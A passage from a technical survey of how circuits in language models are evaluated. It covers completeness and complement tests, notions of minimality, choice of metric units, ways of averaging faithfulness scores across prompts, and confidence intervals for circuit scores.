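Many later papers use "completeness" for a simpler test, in which researchers ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and check that the behaviour disappears. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) adopt this complement test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They explain that others turned to it because Wang and colleagues' score is unreliable when researchers sample too few subsets $K$.

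Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give a typical version. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only eight neurons per MLP block to be active at each token, and looked for circuits of neurons that predict a particular next word. They score a circuit by

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}},$$

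where $P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability that the intact model gives to the word, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with all other neurons set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with the circuit's own neurons set to zero. (In these formulas $F$ and $C$ are scores, not the logit difference and the circuit.) Ideally $F$ is 1 and $C$ is 0, so a lower "completeness" score is better.

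For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons reached $F = 0.96$ and $C = 0.20$ on the word "eat". Ablating 11 random neurons instead left $C$ at about 0.998. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", just three neurons gave $F = 0.96$ on "mirror", but ablating them left $C$ at 0.91. Korznikov and colleagues interpret such results as a sign of redundant pathways. Like $C_1$ in the OR example, these three neurons are sufficient for the answer but not necessary.

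The faithfulness test checks whether a circuit is sufficient, and the complement test checks whether it is necessary. A circuit can pass both and still fail Wang and colleagues' criterion, which is stricter. Suppose each route in the OR example has two parts that must both work, $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the first route and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the second. As before, the logit difference is 3 if at least one route is intact and 0 otherwise.

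| Proposed circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the model without it | Largest gap over all $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $a_1, b_1$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $a_1, a_2, b_1$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit $a_1, a_2, b_1$ is faithful, and removing it destroys the behaviour because it takes one part from each route, but it omits $b_2$. Wang and colleagues' criterion detects the omission when $K$ contains $a_1$ but not $b_1$, since the circuit then fails while the model still has its second route. The complement test can't detect it because it checks only the case $K = C$, where the circuit is empty and the gap is $|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$. If the empty circuit scores 0, any circuit that meets the criterion for every $K$ also passes the complement test, but the reverse doesn't hold. Using the complement test instead of a small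 sample of subsets takes less computation and makes the result easier to reproduce, but it checks only one subset.

Chen and colleagues reach a matching result for edges. They treat a circuit as a combination of AND gates, which need all their inputs; OR gates, which need any one; and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The smallest faithful circuit includes every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the complement test includes every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

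Most discovery methods corrupt edges in a clean run, so they tend to miss OR edges. Chen and colleagues therefore modified three methods, including ACDC and EAP, to also restore clean activations in a corrupted run. On IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the circuits found by the modified methods hurt the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by the original methods. Faithfulness hardly changed, as expected if the original circuits had mainly been missing redundant edges.

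A circuit can also pass the complement test simply by including a part that the model needs for almost everything. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out only the first MLP block of GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the IOI logit difference. A circuit consisting of that block alone would pass, although it can't do the task by itself and may have nothing specific to do with names. Comparing the damage with that caused by knocking out random circuits helps to rule out general fragility, but a random circuit will seldom include a part as important as this block.

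### Objections to the formal definition

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Niels and Iván, uses small invented networks to argue that Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "complete". One objection is that the formula only removes parts, whereas the natural way to test for missing parts is to add some and see if the circuit improves. Removal still reveals omissions indirectly, as the OR example shows, because the omitted parts stay in the model and keep it working. But a large gap doesn't identify the missing part, so finding it takes a further search, like the one in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

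They also object that the criterion includes faithfulness, which is the case where $K$ is empty. An unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete, and the score adds no information about why. One remedy is to compare how much the circuit and the model each lose when $K$ is removed:

$$\big|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus K)] - [F(C) - F(C \setminus K)]\,\big|.$$

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this relative version for its figures of 0.47, 0.30 and 0.24. The relative version has its own fault, which is that the gap can be zero for an incomplete circuit. This happens in one of Niels and Iván's networks, which scores 0.5 for a subtask that only node $A$ performs and 0.5 for another that either $B_1$ or $B_2$ can perform. If the circuit contains only $A$, removing $A$ lowers the circuit's score from 0.5 to 0 and the model's from 1 to 0.5. Both lose 0.5, so the relative gap is zero, although the circuit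 omits the second subtask. A researcher who uses the relative version therefore also has to report faithfulness.

Deleting a part can also make an incomplete circuit complete. In another of their networks, node $A$ does the task by itself, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit made of $A$ and the +1 node gives wrong answers, so it counts as incomplete. Deleting the +1 node leaves $A$, which counts as complete. One can reply that the first circuit really was missing the −1 node, and that adding it would also have fixed the circuit. The example also depends on zero ablation. With mean ablation, the −1 node would still output −1 even outside the circuit, and the problem would vanish. Niels and Iván note, however, that a similar problem arises when the two outputs aren't perfectly constant.

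Finally, they note that a complete circuit has to contain every backup, and they consider this a debatable design choice. The backups matter to someone who wants to disable a behaviour or predict what will happen when part of the model is damaged. But if the aim is to explain the intact model's answer on ordinary prompts, a head that contributes nothing on those prompts could reasonably be left out. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, though, most of the IOI heads they could test don't fit that description, because those heads already respond to the upstream signal when nothing has been ablated.

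## How is minimality tested?

Removing a circuit's parts one at a time to see whether the score changes does not reliably identify idle parts when the circuit contains backups. In the OR example, a circuit with both routes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, still scores 3 after losing any one part, so every part looks idle.

Wang and colleagues therefore allow other parts to be removed first. By their criterion, a circuit $C$ is minimal if for every part $v$ there is some set $K$ of other parts in the circuit that makes

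$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

large, where $F$ is again the average logit difference. If $v$ belongs to $C_1$, a researcher can choose $K = C_2$. With the second route gone the circuit still scores 3, and removing $v$ as well takes it to 0.

Completeness requires a small gap for every $K$, but a single suitable $K$ is enough to show that a given part meets the minimality requirement, provided that the measurement is accurate.

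### How much must a head matter?

Wang and colleagues chose $K$ separately for each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, usually taking the rest of the head's own class. For six of the eight backups, they removed the three name movers, then the backups one at a time, and credited each backup with the change that followed its removal. The table gives some of the results, with heads numbered by layer and position (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9).

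| Head | Class | $F$ without $K$ | $F$ without $K$ and the head | Change, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | 1.49 | 1.37 | 3% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the circuit contains no irrelevant heads, although some contribute little.

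The criterion sets no threshold, so it is hard to say whether 1% is enough. The two weakest heads, 9.0 and 11.9, each moved the score by 0.04. The whole circuit scores 2.62 in the same results, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10, so the choice of prompts or some other detail may matter far more than either head. Each head also has $2^{25}$ possible sets $K$, about 34 million, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true effect. A fairer test would run the same search for heads outside the circuit and check that they score lower. Shi and colleagues (2024) later built a statistical test on a similar comparison. Wang and colleagues note that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, which suggests that some of the heads they left out might have passed too.

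The criterion also ignores the direction of the change. Head 9.6 is a name mover, so it should raise the logit of "Mary", but removing it after the other two name movers raised the score, perhaps because the backups overcompensated. A high minimality score therefore shows only that a head has some effect, which doesn't confirm the role the researchers assign to it.

### Four strengths of minimality

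Other definitions set a threshold for faithfulness. The minimality of a circuit that meets the threshold then depends on what a researcher could remove without making it fail. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proposed the weakest of these definitions, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, expanded the set to four definitions.

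| Strength | Requirement for a circuit that passes |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part makes it fail |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part makes it fail |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts, of whatever size, makes it fail |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit anywhere in the model passes with fewer parts |

Suppose a model has three parts, which add 4, 3 and −3 to the logit difference. The full model scores 4, and a circuit passes if it scores within 1 of that.

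| Parts kept | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 and −3 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | No |
| 4 and −3 | 1 | No |
| 4 and 3 | 7 | No |
| 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes, just |
| −3 | −3 | No |

The circuit with all three parts is locally minimal, because it fails if any one of them is missing. But it isn't subset-minimal, because the second and third parts cancel and the first part alone still scores 4. Removing one part at a time from the full circuit wouldn't reveal this. The second part also passes by itself, at the edge of the tolerance. The model therefore has two cardinally minimal circuits, and a researcher who chose the second would attribute the behaviour to a part whose effect is cancelled in the full model.

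If the model had a fourth part that contributed nothing, the circuit with all four would be quasi-minimal but not locally minimal. To separate the two strongest versions, Hadad and colleagues use a small network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that outputs $x_2$. The network combines its parts' outputs by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One part computes $x_1$ and another computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. Together they produce $x_2$, but neither does so alone, so the pair is subset-minimal. A third part computes $x_2$ directly, so it alone is the cardinally minimal circuit.

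If a circuit only has to be faithful to pass, all four definitions favour circuits that leave out backups. In the network with two routes, the circuit containing both isn't even quasi-minimal, since no single removal makes it fail. Either route alone can be subset-minimal, but it is incomplete. A researcher who wants to keep the backups has to require completeness too. The circuit with both routes then passes, but fails if any part is removed.

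### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find small circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons, like a transformer's MLP blocks. Their basic problem is to find a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the network on one input. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Many of the problems are also hard to approximate, so even finding a circuit that is guaranteed to be nearly the smallest can be hard. These are worst-case results, and the search may be easier in a particular trained network.

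A quasi-minimal circuit takes much less computation to find. The researcher puts the parts in some order and uses binary search to find a point where the circuit passes but removing the next part makes it fail. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this would take about 15 tests. The search identifies one part that matters, but the circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary ones.

A more thorough search starts with the whole model and tries removing each part once, leaving it out if the circuit still passes. ACDC works roughly this way. Parts needed early on may become removable later, so to guarantee local minimality the researcher has to repeat the process until a full round removes nothing. In GPT-2 small, that could take up to 528 million tests if each round removed only one edge.

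Even then the circuit might not be subset-minimal. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network like the one above, in which two units cancel each other out and a third computes the answer. Removing any one unit breaks the network, so the search stops immediately and returns the whole network.

They also prove that a single round is enough to reach subset minimality if the pass mark is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Suppose the search returned a circuit $C$ with a smaller passing circuit $C'$ inside it, and let $c$ be a part of $C$ that isn't in $C'$. When the search tried removing $c$, the remaining circuit still contained all of $C'$, so by monotonicity it passed. The search would then have removed $c$, which contradicts $c$ being in $C$.

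Ordinary faithfulness scores are not monotonic, so a circuit that passes can fail when more parts are added. In the example with cancelling parts, the first part passes alone but fails when the second is added. Similarly, with a tolerance of 0.2, the naive IOI circuit would pass with a gap of 0.1, but the full circuit of 26 heads would fail with a gap of 0.46.

### Provably minimal circuits in small networks

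Hadad and colleagues get monotonicity with a stricter test. A circuit passes only if it stays close to the model on every input in a continuous region, whatever values the parts outside the circuit take from inputs in that region or a wider one. Adding a part to the circuit fixes that part at its actual value, which the test already covered, so the worst-case difference from the model can't increase.

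The proof assumes that activations from different inputs can be mixed freely. Real activations depend on one another, and a mixture of two inputs' activations may not correspond to any single input. In the minimality experiment, all the replacement values came from one nearby image at a time, so the design did not guarantee that the assumption held.

To check a whole region, they use α,β-CROWN, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. They join the model and the circuit into one network so that the program can bound the difference between their outputs. They tested the method on four small vision networks with 8 to 72 parts, where each part is a neuron or a convolutional filter. The smallest classifier has 34 neurons and recognises handwritten digits.

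Hadad and colleagues also ran a search that tested each circuit of the digit network on only three sample images. It took 0.3 seconds and found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of these stayed within the tolerance on all nearby images. The search with guarantees took about ten minutes and found circuits averaging 15.8 neurons, all of which were guaranteed to stay within the tolerance. When the researchers raised the permitted change to each pixel from 0.005 to 0.05, the average size rose from 14.5 neurons to 28.8. Many neurons that seem unnecessary on a few images are therefore needed on slightly different ones, so a circuit can be small because it was tested on too few images or too narrow a range of changes.

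Hadad and colleagues look for cardinally minimal circuits using blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal makes the model fail. Suppose a model needs part $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$. Its smallest blocking sets are $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$. A circuit with no part from one of these sets would fail, so every passing circuit must include at least one part from each. The smallest sets that do so are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$, which are therefore the smallest passing circuits. This method always finds the smallest passing circuits if the pass mark is monotonic and the researcher has found all the blocking sets. Finding only some of them still gives a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit.

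Hadad and colleagues tried this on the digit network with 50 images, looking for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image required thousands of calls to the verification program. In some cases the circuit from the one-round search matched the lower bound in size, so no smaller one could exist. Applying the method to language models would require much better verification programs, and they acknowledge that current ones are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

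### Having few edges is not the same as being minimal

Most papers on language models report the number of edges in a circuit instead. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) calls this number "minimality". It uses reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small, and compares the resulting circuits with those of ACDC and EAP-IG. It measures faithfulness by KL divergence, on a scale where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

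On IOI, the smallest ACDC circuit that reached 0.90 had 211 edges. EAP-IG needed 1,000 or 1,500 edges to reach 0.91, depending on the metric used to rank edges, and the trained program kept 1,123 edges and scored 0.96. If the pass mark is 0.90, the ACDC circuit proves that the other circuits aren't cardinally minimal. But 211 may not be the smallest possible number, because Khadka tried only three thresholds for ACDC, and another threshold or search order might have produced a smaller circuit.

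An edge count also means little without a faithfulness score. On the task of naming a country's capital, ACDC's best circuit had only 113 edges, but its faithfulness was just 0.72. Even a curve of faithfulness against size doesn't show whether a given circuit needs all its edges, which can be true of a circuit with 10,000 edges and false of one with 200.

Some behaviours may need large circuits. Khadka left out induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit required a candidate set of about 16,000 edges, half the graph. It is unclear how much of that size is due to the behaviour itself, because Khadka chose the candidates using EAP-IG, which may have ranked some important edges too low.

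The number of parts is only one measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish it from the length of an explanation's description and from the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. Counting treats simple and complicated parts alike, so an entire MLP block can count the same as one attention head. Conversely, a circuit of ninety heads that all do the same job has many parts but a short description.

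### Behaviours spread over many heads

Gao and Gao describe such a case in their study of how Qwen3-4B learns labels from examples in the prompt. About ninety attention heads, which they call readers, find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels. About two dozen others, which they call brakes, suppress the most recent label.

No single reader or brake is necessary. Removing the most important reader lowered the margin between the right and wrong labels by 0.09, and removing any one head lowered it by at most 0.14. But removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The contrast was even larger in Llama-3.2-3B, where 271 of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested changed the margin by no more than 0.03 when removed alone, but removing the 24 heads they ranked as brakes raised it by 1.90, compared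 with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

Gao and Gao explain the large numbers of heads by the limited strength of each one. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 has to come from at least seven heads. That doesn't explain why there are as many as ninety. The readers also don't seem to be interchangeable copies. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers, the margin fell by 0.89 on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse.

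These results show that the circuit lacks a small set of individually necessary heads. It could still meet Wang and colleagues' criterion, which counts a reader as necessary if it matters once other readers are removed. Gao and Gao did not test this. They report results for the readers and brakes as groups and compare each group with random sets of heads.

A pass mark can make the choice of heads arbitrary in a circuit like this. Suppose twenty readers each contribute an equal share of the 0.74, or 0.037, their effects add, and a circuit passes if it is within 0.1 of the full margin. A researcher could then drop any two readers but not three. There are 190 such pairs, so the search could end with any of 190 locally minimal circuits, depending only on the order in which it tried the heads.

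## How should effect sizes and uncertainty be reported?

In Wang and colleagues' minimality test, the two weakest heads in the IOI circuit each changed the average logit difference by 0.04. Whether that is a small real effect or noise depends on how much the measurement varies between prompts and how many prompts went into the average. Even a precisely measured effect can look large in one unit and negligible in another.

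### The choice of unit

Suppose a component always adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model gives no probability to any other word. The table shows the results of ablating the component on three prompts.

| Logit difference before | After | Fall in probability of "Mary" | Does the top answer change? | KL divergence | Logit difference kept |
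|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 points | No | 0.03 | 60% |
| 1 | −1 | 46 points | Yes | 0.46 | −100% |
| −4 | −6 | 2 points | No | 0.02 | 150% |

The component does the same thing on all three prompts, but only the change in logit difference is the same each time. This is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference. A component's effect on a probability depends on what the other components have already done.

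Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If ten components contribute equally, ablating one may change no answers, or it may flip an answer and make that component seem decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider accuracy reasonable for a final test of a whole circuit, where the question is whether the circuit gets the answer right. KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an ablation helped or hurt. It can also fail numerically. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, got infinite values in Pythia-160M because the computer had rounded some tiny probabilities to zero.

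A probability metric can miss components that work against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They corrupted IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time to its clean value and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Restoring a negative name mover should lower the probability of "Mary". But that probability averaged only 0.03 after the corruption, so no head could lower the average by more than that, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to be flagged. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022 and was not flagged. Using the logit difference instead flagged both heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by replacing all the names with unrelated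 ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads.

The unit can also change where a behaviour seems to be located. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

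The logit difference can mislead in these restoration experiments too, because the corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer and simply damaging the model weakens that preference. If the clean logit difference is 3 and the corrupted one is −3, a patch that removes the model's preference gives a difference of 0, which looks like recovering half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, since this takes little time once the model has run.

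Later researchers have mostly kept this advice about units and turned to other problems, such as how to normalise and average the scores. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one site at a time can miss effects that depend on several sites jointly, whatever unit is used. When outputs are cubic functions of the sites' activity and the connections are affine (linear plus a constant), single-site patching can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of these functions with two sites, or 71.4% with five. Those shares equal the proportion of terms that combine different sites, which is 3 out of 10 in a cubic of two variables and 40 out of 56 in a cubic of five. Single-component effects may therefore not add up to the whole behaviour, even if each is measured precisely.

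### Negative scores and scores above 100%

Percentages are easier to compare across tasks than logits, but some researchers clip them to the range from 0 to 100%, which discards information. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, leave their normalised scores unclipped. They tested a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that ask which object is in a given box. It scored −0.17, so it favoured the right answer less than the empty circuit did. Clipping would have raised its score to 0, the same as the empty circuit's.

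Clipping scores at 100% can also hide the absence of components that oppose the right answer, like the negative name movers. Suppose a model's helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and its opposing components subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with two-thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the opposing components also scores 4, or 100%. Adding the remaining helpful components raises the score to 150%, even though the circuit now contains more of the real mechanism. With clipping, both circuits would score 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda call judging circuits with negative components an unsolved problem.

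Clipping each prompt's score before averaging also distorts the average, either up or down. Two prompts with scores of 160% and 40% average 100%, but 70% after clipping. Scores of −60% and 100% average 20%, but 50% after clipping.

### Two ways to average

Let $m_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ the circuit's. Over $n$ prompts, a researcher can compute either of two percentages:

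$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

They can give very different answers, even with only two prompts.

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | −0.4 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% | +0.4 |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 295% | 0 |

The ratio of means is 2.05/2.05, or 100%, and the mean of ratios is 295%, yet the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. The ratio of means is 100% because the two errors cancel. It is an average of the individual ratios weighted by $m_i$, so the first prompt gets 98% of the weight. The mean of ratios weights both prompts equally, so it is dominated by the second prompt, whose tiny denominator makes its ratio very large. The mean absolute gap measures the error directly and is 0.4, about 20% of the model's average logit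 difference.

Wang and colleagues' 87% is a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, the IOI circuit scored substantially higher. The percentages had an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, since very high and very low scores can cancel out to give a good average.

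### Do the outliers matter?

If the circuit's logit difference is 3 and the model's is 0.015, the ratio is 20,000%. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, this one prompt would raise the mean of ratios by 20 percentage points. Wu and colleagues argue that such scores reveal little about the circuit. They define unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\,\right|,$$

where $Q_M$ is the change in the full model's output metric between the corrupted and clean prompts, and $Q_C$ is the circuit's change.

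In one experiment, Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, and found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt. Although each circuit had to suit only one prompt, unfaithfulness still varied greatly. It was low for most prompts but reached about 20 for one. That prompt's score was also erratic across circuit sizes, at 0.267 with only 31 edges and about 80 at a larger size. To reduce this noise, they gave each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger one. The highest scores came from prompts where $Q_M$ was close to zero, whereas the raw gap, $|Q_C - Q_M|$, tended to be larger where $Q_M$ was larger. The extreme scores therefore came from dividing by a small $Q_M$, not from unusually large errors.

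They call the mechanism selective contribution scaling. When the model responds more strongly to one prompt than to another, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. The minor edges therefore account for a larger share of a weak response, and a circuit that omits them does relatively badly on that prompt. The two prompts in the table above fit this description if contributions add. The circuit's contribution falls from 3.6 on the first prompt to 0.5 on the second, but the contribution of everything outside it stays the same size, at 0.4 and −0.4. The omitted contribution is a tenth the size of the model's response on the first prompt and four times the size of its response on the second.

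Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio of means, which gives little weight to prompts with a weak response. They add that discovery methods usually average each edge's score over all prompts, which amounts to explaining the model's summed behaviour, and that the ratio of means measures the circuit against the same sum.

Their account of the extreme outliers is convincing, but it doesn't fully answer Miller and colleagues. The interquartile range leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so a few tiny denominators can't explain a range of 50 points. On a prompt with the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, 50 points is about 1.8 logits. The ratio of means also lets errors of opposite sign cancel, which is what worried Miller and colleagues. If raw gaps grow with the strength of the response, the circuit's largest absolute errors come on the prompts where the model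 shows the behaviour most clearly, and there is no obvious reason to excuse those errors.

The evidence is also indirect, because Wu and colleagues tested circuits found by their own discovery method, not Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to templates where nearly every prompt already had a good score. On one task the raw gap rose and then fell as the response grew, so they left out the top 30% of the range when checking the trend. The ratio of means is still the better single number, but a paper that reports it should also show the distribution of the raw gaps, $c_i - m_i$, which involves no division and shows errors that would cancel in an average.

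### The worst prompts

A circuit can also score well on average because it fails only on rare prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. One was the IOI circuit. Another was the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. They then resampled everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on all million pairs.

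| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the average KL divergence for IOI, 5.15, is poor. If the full model were certain of one word, that divergence would mean the circuit gave the word a probability of only $e^{-5.15}$, or 0.6%. However, the test was harsher than usual because the corrupted prompt could differ in object and place as well as names, whereas only the names differed in the original dataset.

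Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but active in romantic ones. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompts didn't contain it. The greater-than circuit held up better, since its top answer still matched the model's in its ten worst cases. In those cases, the clean prompt had a late year, which allows few answers, and the corrupted prompt had an early year, which allows nearly all answers.

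The maximum is hard to compare between papers because it tends to rise as researchers test more prompts. A high percentile is more stable, and researchers can put an upper bound on it without assuming a shape for the distribution. For example, the chance that 59 independent results all fall below the true 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The largest of 59 results is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. This bound may be far too high, and a tighter one takes more data. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that using the sample's 96th percentile as the bound, instead of its maximum, takes 1,282 results. Their million pairs are not independent because each prompt appears in a thousand of them, so they suggest conservatively counting the pairs as 1,000 independent results.

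A percentile also describes performance only on the kinds of prompt in the sample. The IOI dataset had just eight objects, and the circuit might do worse on prompts with other objects.

### Intervals for a stated quantity

An interval around a score is meaningful only if the paper specifies what the score estimates. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) asks researchers to express the score as an average over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. An interval for the IOI circuit's 87% score would apply to new names in the same sentence templates, but not to new templates or a different replacement value.

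The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. A researcher with 1,000 prompts draws 1,000 from them at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% interval. Each draw should keep the model's and circuit's results for a prompt together, and the prompts should not be the ones used to find the circuit. The method works badly for a mean of ratios with extreme outliers. About 37% of the resamples will omit any given prompt, so the score can jump depending on whether one outlier is included.

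Rai, Geva and Yao use the bootstrap to decide whether a circuit has failed on a new version of a task, such as IOI with three people instead of two. They estimate how much scores vary by chance on each version's 200 test prompts, and count a drop in faithfulness as a failure only if it exceeds the larger of the two estimates.

For a score that always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality provides a guaranteed interval and shows in advance how many prompts it will take. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$, a researcher needs

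$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent prompts. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, $n$ must be at least $\ln(40)/0.005 \approx 737.8$, so 738 prompts are enough. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to 2,952.

The number of prompts needed also grows with the square of the score's range. If faithfulness could vary from −1 to 2, the same margin would take 6,640 prompts, and if the score had no limits, the formula would not apply. Asiaee therefore clips each prompt's recovery score to between 0 and 1, and argues that extreme values often come from unnatural activations. But clipping hides negative scores and scores above 1. A researcher can avoid it by choosing a score that is already bounded, such as the share of prompts on which the circuit's logit difference is within 0.5 of the model's.

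### Checking results as they come in

The figure of 738 assumes that the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. In practice, people often check the results after every hundred prompts and stop when the interval looks good enough. Each check adds another chance of error, so the true error rate can be well above 5%. Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for each sample size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these intervals contain the true average. This guarantee holds however often the researcher checks and whenever they stop.

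The simplest version divides the permitted error among all sample sizes. It allows $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at size $n$, and these amounts add up to $\delta$. The half-width of the interval is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

At 738 prompts this is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and getting down to 0.05 takes about 4,200 prompts.

A second version is based on betting and usually needs far fewer prompts. To test whether the true average could be $m$, the researcher simulates a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether each prompt's score will be above or below $m$. A score of $Y_t$ multiplies the gambler's capital by $1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)$, where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20 dollars, the researcher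 can rule out $m$ with 95% confidence. When scores vary little from prompt to prompt, the gambler quickly learns how to bet, and the interval of values not ruled out shrinks fast.

Asiaee tried both versions on IOI in GPT-2 small, restoring the clean activations of 3 to 13 heads in a corrupted run. After 2,000 prompts, the half-width was about 0.070 with the simple version and 0.005 with betting. Establishing that 13 heads recovered at least 90% of the behaviour took 1,875 prompts with the simple version and 102 with betting.

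These intervals are precise, but Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses only how to estimate a chosen quantity, not whether that quantity captures the real mechanism. For example, restoring just three name movers gave an average recovery of 0.964. That doesn't mean three heads do the whole task, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a late component's clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps.

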